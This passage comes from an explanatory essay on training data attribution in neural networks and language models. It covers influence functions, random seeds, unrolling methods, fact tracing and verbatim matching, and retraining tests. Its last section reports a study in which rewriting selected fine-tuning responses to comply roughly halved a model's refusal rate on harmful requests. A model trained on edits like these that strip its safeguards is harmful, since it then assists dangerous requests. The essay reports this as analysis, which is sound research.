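where G is a simplified Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature, and I is the identity matrix. This is the formula that many programs already use. Bae, Ng and colleagues call the exact solution the proximal Bregman response function. In plain terms, it describes what happens if someone nudges the finished network to forget one example while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, as close as possible to what they were.

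They tested this on networks trained on MNIST by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table shows the correlations between the influence estimates and the changes in test loss under three procedures.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished network | Nudging the finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
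| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations with nudging are high for every network. With only 20 removals, a correlation needs to be above roughly 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance, so most of the retraining figures are compatible with no relationship. One or two outliers probably explain the −0.55, since the rank correlation for the same network was 0.01. Basu and colleagues earlier found that estimates matched retraining better for some of these types of network. This is perhaps because they removed the examples with the highest estimated influence, whereas random examples usually have very little.

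Later work largely accepts this account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and presents the new formulation as a way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped estimate as an exact influence on a different object instead of an approximation to retraining.

Whether the different object is enough depends on what the person asking needs to know. Bae, Ng and colleagues show that it can identify mislabelled examples, which may be all an engineer needs. But an applicant who wants to know whether the bank would have approved her with one label corrected is asking about retraining. A small adjustment to the finished model keeps most of the wrong label's effects, including any effect on how the model represents other borrowers.

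### Chance in training

Training a network usually starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. If two seeds give different predictions on the same data, the data alone don't explain either prediction.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared this random variation with the effect of single examples. They trained small convolutional networks on 150 images of three handwritten digits and on 500 images from CIFAR-10. They removed each training image in turn, repeated each training run with ten sets of starting parameters, and kept the last five versions of the network from each run. This let them study all 135,000 pairs of training and test images for the digits and all 250,000 for CIFAR-10.

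For each pair they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large an effect by chance if the training image made no difference. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. The averages were 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. With the starting parameters fixed and only the order of the images varying, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting parameters were the larger source of noise. More complex models were also noisier. With fixed starting parameters, adding a layer raised the average for the digits from 0.025 to 0.370, and using a vision transformer raised it to 0.786.

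These figures probably exaggerate the noise. Nguyen, Seo and Oh trained a network from each set of starting parameters both with and without the image, so they could have compared the two networks in each pair. Their variance formula instead compares every network trained with the image to every network trained without it. Differences due to the starting parameters therefore count as noise, even if they would cancel within each pair. An average p-value of 0.692 also suggests that the noise is exaggerated, since pure chance should give about 0.5.

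A bank that retrains once with a new seed still can't tell how much of the change comes from the label. Nguyen, Seo and Oh recommend relying on influence only for pairs with a consistent effect. They found such pairs in most of their experiments, but the pairs were rare, and finding them takes the repeated retraining that influence functions are supposed to avoid. Kabra and colleagues had already dealt with the same problem by increasing each example's weight.

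In the experiment that Nguyen, Seo and Oh describe in detail, none of the estimation methods they tested matched the average effect of retraining. The estimates agreed better with the effect of one more training step on the example, which fits Bae, Ng and colleagues' finding about nudges. The cosine between gradients, which Hanawa and colleagues had recommended for explanations, was suspiciously stable, with an average p-value of 0.003 for the digits, compared with 0.331 for actual retraining. An engineer who got consistent results from it across several seeds might therefore trust it too much.

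Random seeds are less of a problem for justifying examples, because the definition concerns one finished model. Training with another seed might have created or removed a pocket, but that doesn't change whether a path exists in the model that refused the applicant. The result still depends on the chosen distance and epsilon, and on the labels being correct.

### Following the effect through training

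SOURCE, a method proposed by Bae, Lin and colleagues, estimates influence from the course of training instead of from the final parameters alone. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of examples. Giving one example slightly more weight changes every step that uses it, and later steps alter the effects of those changes. A calculation called unrolling adds up what remains of these effects at the end of training to get the example's effect on the final parameters.

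A training step with learning rate η multiplies any earlier shift in the parameters by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the loss. For a single parameter with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step multiplies the shift by 0.8, so only 11 per cent of it is left after ten steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 99 per cent is left. An example's early effect therefore fades in directions of high curvature and persists in directions of low curvature. The ordinary influence function relies on the assumption that training has finished, which is wrong in the low-curvature directions.

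Exact unrolling of this kind takes a lot of memory because the program must store the network's state at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no one who had applied it to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. It needs only a few saved versions of the network, called checkpoints, and with C checkpoints it takes about C times as much computation as influence functions. Bae, Lin and colleagues used at most six checkpoints in their experiments.

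With a single segment, SOURCE is almost the same as a damped influence function with λ = 1/(learning rate × number of steps). Engineers added damping to make the Hessian invertible, but it also acts much like stopping training early, which leaves the parameters close to where they started along flat directions.

Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. They compared it with influence functions and three other methods using the linear datamodeling score. SOURCE did best on every task when each method used one trained model, and on all but one task when the methods averaged over ten models. Its advantage was largest for networks whose training stopped early and for those trained on one dataset and then another, stages that influence functions cannot separate.

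These results resolve the objection about unfinished training, at least for models of this size. They don't remove the noise from random seeds, because the score compares the estimates with an average over several retrainings. The reported scores are also for subsets containing half the training data, so they are weak evidence of whether SOURCE can identify a single decisive label.

### Fixing the seed

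Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, get rid of the noise by changing the question. Other methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average if the data were different. Ilyas and Engstrom ask how one particular model would have behaved if its training had started from the same parameters and taken the examples in the same order. They divide the error of any estimate into two parts:

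average squared error = (estimate − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

A better method can reduce only the first part. The variance comes from chance, which no method can predict from the data. If everything but the data is fixed, the outcome has no variance and a perfect estimate is possible.

MAGIC gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and computes the exact derivative of the model's output with respect to each weight through the whole of training. This derivative is called a metagradient. To predict the effect of removing some examples, MAGIC adds up the derivatives for their weights and reverses the sign. It doesn't require the loss to be convex or training to converge, because it differentiates the training run that actually took place.

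REPLAY, the program that computes metagradients, works backwards from the end of training. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC in imitation learning (training a program on demonstrations), explains that REPLAY saves memory by keeping only a few checkpoints and repeating the training steps between them when it needs a state it didn't store. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), processing a training run of T steps takes T + T log T steps and memory proportional to log T. For 10,000 steps and base-2 logarithms, this is about 14 times the computation of the original training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the computation more favorably, as comparable to that of training.

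One metagradient covers the effect of every training example on one test example, while retraining with a changed label covers the effect of one training example on every test example. For a single disputed refusal and 11,407 records, MAGIC would take about as much computation as 14 trainings, while retraining for each record would take more than 11,000. If the bank wanted to examine how one suspicious record affects all its applicants, retraining once with the same seed would take less computation than MAGIC.

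Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 per cent of the training data, retrained and compared the results with their predictions. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, trained on instructions and responses, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. This is strong evidence that earlier estimates were weak in deep networks mostly because of poor approximations and random seeds, not because of a fundamental obstacle to tracing predictions back to data.

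It is weaker evidence about relabelling. In a random set, some examples help a prediction and others hurt it, so the total effect is usually modest. The examples in a set chosen to reverse a prediction all push it in the same direction, and relabelling an example that the model fits well has a much larger effect than removing it. The formula's estimate is still linear, so it could fail as it did for the thirteen relabelled loans, which turned out to be one too few. Bae, Ng and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more data. Changing many examples may therefore have too large an effect for the formula to estimate accurately, even though removing just one may have too little effect to measure without a fixed seed.

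MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a slightly larger change in an example's weight produces a proportionally larger change in the output. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training routines aren't smooth, and that adding up separate scores can't give a good estimate for those routines. An engineer can often build a smooth version of a routine. But if the bank's model is already in use and its training wasn't smooth, she would have to train a new model, which might not refuse the same applicant.

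An auditor who uses a fixed seed needs the bank to have recorded it, along with the order of the examples and every setting. She also has to decide how to interpret the result. Suppose correcting one label reverses the refusal with the bank's seed but with only one in ten other seeds. The label was decisive for the model that refused the applicant, but the refusal also depended on the random choice of seed. To separate the label's effect from the seed's, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the estimates over many seeds, which multiplies the computation by the number of seeds.

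## How does the distinction apply to language models?

The distinction applies to language models, but "cause" and "justify" need new definitions. A training text causes an answer if removing or altering that text before training would have changed the answer. A text justifies an answer if it states or implies the same thing. In experiments, the texts that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer.

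### Why text needs new definitions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a method for attributing predictions in large models, points out that filling in missing tokens is a series of classifications with one class per token. So the model is still a classifier, but it has tens of thousands of classes, and a short answer may take a hundred classifications.

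A training document likewise has a label for every token, because the model learns to predict each one from its context. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) gives the usual way of extending the influence formula. The influence of a document D on a generated text A is the sum over all pairs of tokens:

Σ over i in A, Σ over j in D of gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gⱼ

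Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on token i, and H is the Hessian, as before.

This covers removing a document, but relabelling has no obvious counterpart for text. A loan marked "defaulted" has only one other possible label, whereas an engineer could replace a sentence with countless others and has to choose one.

Justification by a path is harder to adapt. Prompts consist of whole tokens, so there is no continuous series of prompts between two questions. "The same class" would have to mean "the same answer", however the model words it. Even if a path existed, it wouldn't show that the training text at its end was relevant to the answer's claims.

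### Contributive and corroborative attribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two tasks that researchers call "attribution". Contributive attribution means finding the training texts that led the model to its output. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that support the output, as citations do.

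Worledge and colleagues decide whether a text contributed to a model's output by comparing the model with one trained without that text. The comparison can use the loss, as influence functions do, or the meaning of the output. Suppose a model says that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without a particular web page answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the page contributed to the original answer, because the new answer doesn't imply the original one. If the new answer is "3,475,000 metres", the page didn't contribute in this sense, even if the loss changed a lot, because the two answers mean the same thing. Worledge and colleagues knew of no one who had yet used meaning in this way for large language models.

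Contributive attribution tests whether a training example is responsible for an answer by comparing models trained with and without it. Asking whether the models' answers differ in meaning corresponds to asking whether a prediction flips. But language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same model can give two different answers to one question. A fair comparison has to fix the random choices or use many answers from each model.

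Worledge and colleagues list three possible standards for corroboration: the source contains the output word for word, the source says the same thing in other words, or the output follows logically from the source. A corroborating source, like a justifying example, need not have helped to produce the output. But unlike justification, which depends on the model's boundaries, corroboration depends only on the output and the source. The same sources would therefore corroborate the same answer from a different model, and they could include pages published after training ended.

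Corroboration is also much more selective than justification. One correctly classified image of a dog may justify the prediction for every image that a network calls a dog, but a page that gives the moon's diameter corroborates only what it states. Neither criterion protects against errors in the data. A page with the wrong diameter, for example, corroborates any answer that repeats it. For fact-checking, Worledge and colleagues therefore assume that the sources are trustworthy, up to date and consistent with each other.

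Some tasks need both kinds of source. A lawyer drafting a rental contract with a model wants corroborating sources to check that the contract follows local law, and contributive sources to see whether the model borrowed clauses from another state's contracts. To establish that a model has memorised a text, an auditor has to show that the output matches the text exactly and that the text strongly influenced the output.

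### Do the passages that state a fact also teach it?

Fact tracing is the search for the training texts that taught a model a particular fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the first benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They took sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, hid the subject or object of a fact in each, and trained an existing language model, mT5, to fill the gap. They kept only the facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. They reasoned that the model must have learned these facts from the new sentences, so for each fact, a tracing method should find the sentences that state it.

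Two of the three methods tested use the model. TracIn compares the gradients of the question and of each training sentence at several points in training, and another method compares the model's internal representations of the two. The third, BM25, is a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. It counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. To save computation, each method ranked only the correct sentences and up to 300 others per question.

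The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct one always comes second. BM25 scored 0.78, internal representations 0.64 and TracIn 0.49. TracIn's score rose to 0.62 when it used gradients from before the extra training. This is strange because TracIn should detect what the extra training taught, and it suggests that much of TracIn's success came from similarity between texts.

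Akyürek and colleagues suspected that two features of the data had favoured BM25. The questions shared many words with the sentences, and mT5 had already seen Wikipedia, so it may have nearly learned some of the facts in advance. They call the second problem saturation. A model that already predicts a fact well has gradients close to zero on it, so a gradient method has little to detect. They therefore invented 5,000 entities, related them at random and gave each several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On these facts, TracIn scored 1.00, internal representations 0.996 and BM25 0.88.

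The model could only have learned the invented facts from the sentences that stated them, taken together. But each fact had 62 correct training examples on average, and Akyürek and colleagues didn't retrain the model with any of them removed. Removing one might have changed nothing, as with the small bank's two defaulted loans at 50 per cent.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, stopped assuming that the passages that state a fact are the ones that affect the model. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and ranked all of them for each of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compares corrected gradients and ignores their length, like the relative influence of Barshan and colleagues. (An older method, TRAK, shows why the size of the search matters.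 It scored 0.401 when it had to beat 300 wrong sentences per fact, and 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences in a Wikipedia collection.)

Gecko is a general-purpose measure of similarity in meaning. Each method received two scores. The first was how high it ranked a passage that stated the fact. The second was the average rise in the probability of the correct answer when the finished model was trained for one more step on each of the method's ten highest-ranked passages separately.

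| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: rise in probability | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| Known to state the fact | – | 0.52% | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had two to four times as much effect on the model. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the passages TrackStar found.

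But the extra training step favours TrackStar. To a first approximation, the effect of a step on a passage depends on how well the passage's gradient aligns with the question's, which is close to what TrackStar measures. The step also shows what the finished model would learn from a passage, rather than what it learned from the passage the first time. If a sentence taught the model a fact early in training, repeating it at the end may do little. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers measure influence by retraining, and that this would take too much compute for a model of this size.

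The passages suggest how a text can affect an answer without stating it. The model correctly predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the passage TrackStar ranked highest was a biography of a Californian professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have predicted the city from the name. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the highest-ranked passage gave his birthplace, Amsterdam, but not his language. Other passages look like noise, such as one about a comics podcast that was retrieved for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

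When the model's answer didn't match the dataset's, TrackStar still found passages that stated the model's answer in 28.5 per cent of cases. Many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset had "comedian", and he is both.

Chang and colleagues found that the two kinds of passage overlapped more as they used larger models and more training data. In later benchmarks, the ranking of methods still depends on the test. In *DATE-LM* (2025), attribution methods beat BM25 when consistently corrupted labels in the training data break the link between shared words and shared facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varies one property of the training texts at a time and finds that repeated facts and distracting passages make attribution worse. It improves the results by adding up the scores of only the highest-scoring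 tokens in each document.

*DataDignity* (2026) uses invented encyclopaedia articles, so that the text that states an answer is also the text that taught it to the model. Methods have to rank the documents that most likely support a response, and the candidates include deceptive documents that never count as correct. Using invented articles controls where the model could have learned a fact, but a method can still succeed by matching a document's content to the response without detecting any effect of the document on the model.

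### Matching an answer to the training data word for word

OLMoTrace applies the strictest of the three standards for corroboration, an exact match, to the entire training data of a large model. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these, the data come to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works through an answer in five steps:

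1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep those with the lowest products. This favours long stretches with unusual words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and merge extracts from the same document.
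5. Rank the documents by BM25 against the question and answer together.

The first step is fast because an index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace shows web pages with the same words. A reader can check where the pages come from. But Liu and colleagues warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as evidence for it.

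The warning about cause applies because the method doesn't use the model's parameters. The same words may appear in thousands of other documents, or the model may have learned the fact from a page that words it differently. Liu and colleagues mention the assumption that texts with matching words are likely to be influential, but don't test it. The warning about support applies because a matching phrase can come from a novel, or from a page that quotes a claim to deny it. Worledge and colleagues' exact-match standard has the same weakness.

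A missing match is also weak evidence that the model didn't use a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code leaves only short matching fragments, which many documents share, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions. Of the matched tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 per cent in the decision itself. Decisions are much shorter than the reasoning before them, which may explain much of the difference, but the matches are still little help in finding where a decision came from.

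### Retraining without the influential texts

Retraining is a practical way to check attributions when the model or the training set is small. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that removes 50 training sequences, one at a time, from a set of 1,024. To average out chance, the test is repeated with 50 seeds, and all models with the same seed share their starting parameters and data order. This takes 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

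For large models, researchers often use a substitute for retraining. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, can compare a method's scores with the results of hundreds of retraining runs. For models too large to retrain that often, it measures how well the method finds texts that logically imply a fact. This amounts to testing whether a method finds the examples responsible for a prediction by checking whether it finds examples that support it, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a method can do well at one and badly at the other.

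Even this substitute isn't available for open-ended writing. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that a generated passage may combine facts and style from many places, so no single training text is the correct answer. The paper relies on Chang and colleagues' extra training step, and reports that full retraining confirms the step is a meaningful measure. This is some reassurance, at least for models small enough to retrain.

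In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small models on controlled selections of text to find out whether influential examples are relevant to the output. They tested three methods, including TrackStar, on points of grammar and on facts. The influential examples were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the grammatical feature or fact being tested. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, follows Bae, Ng and colleagues in treating influence scores as measures of how the finished model would respond to extra weight on a sentence, rather than as predictions of the effect of retraining.

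Removing whole groups of texts can also have surprisingly little effect. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that OLMo models acquire in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples. The habits included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling people that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee used many standard attribution methods to choose which examples to remove, then retrained the models, but most of the habits hardly changed. The methods may have picked the wrong examples, or the remaining examples may have taught the same habits.

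### Rewriting the responses

Fine-tuning data allow something closer to relabelling. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, so an engineer can keep the instruction and replace the response, much as the bank kept a borrower's debt share and changed the outcome. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this replacement with deleting the same examples or doubling their weight.

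They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 examples. They then used influence functions to estimate how extra weight on each example would affect the probability of suitable refusals to 300 separate questions. They called the 1,600 examples with the highest scores "helpful" and the 1,600 with the lowest "harmful". One helpful example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response explaining that she is fictional. One harmful example is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", with a response that confidently compares them.

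Luo and colleagues then changed one group at a time and retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Using larger weights or larger groups did not produce a consistent pattern. Replacing the responses with refusals worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

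| Model | Original data | 1,600 random responses rewritten | "Helpful" responses rewritten | "Harmful" responses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Replacing the responses with a promise to comply made the models decline less often. Both effects generally grew as Luo and colleagues increased the number of rewritten examples from 800 to 3,200.

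Part of the reason may be the same as for relabelling and removal in logistic regression. If the model already predicts the original response closely, deleting that response or giving it more weight makes little difference, but replacing it with a refusal trains the model on something it doesn't already predict.

This doesn't show that the chosen examples caused the models' original refusal rates. Putting refusals into random examples also raised the refusal rate for three of the four models, so some of the effect comes from the new text. Only the difference between chosen and random examples is evidence for the influence scores, and for the harmful group in Gemma3-4B that difference was just 2 points. Luo and colleagues similarly use influence only to select the examples, and they don't treat the result of rewriting as a test of the influence estimate.

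The models also became somewhat worse at declining the right questions. In Qwen3.5-2B, rewriting the harmful group reduced the share of refusals that were appropriate from 75 to 64 per cent. Luo and colleagues call the decline minor, which seems to understate it for this model, although overall accuracy stayed about the same.

They repeated the experiment with OLMo2-7B and refusals of dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the model's safety score was 0.84. It fell to 0.42 when they rewrote the responses in the helpful group to comply, and to 0.63 when they rewrote random examples. But on a set of prompts designed to trick models into misbehaving, rewriting random examples lowered the score most, from 0.69 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for the helpful group and 0.55 for the harmful one. The new responses therefore had a more consistent effect here than the choice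 of which examples to rewrite.

The influence scores may partly reflect the examples' topic rather than what caused one model's behaviour. Examples ranked highly for OLMo2-1B were also effective for the other three models, and many of them involved questions that can't be answered. Luo and colleagues tested this by selecting examples only for how strongly the model's internal representation marked them as unanswerable. Rewriting these to comply worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones, but rewriting them as refusals added little. Many of them probably contained refusals already, so the second rewrite changed little in the training data.
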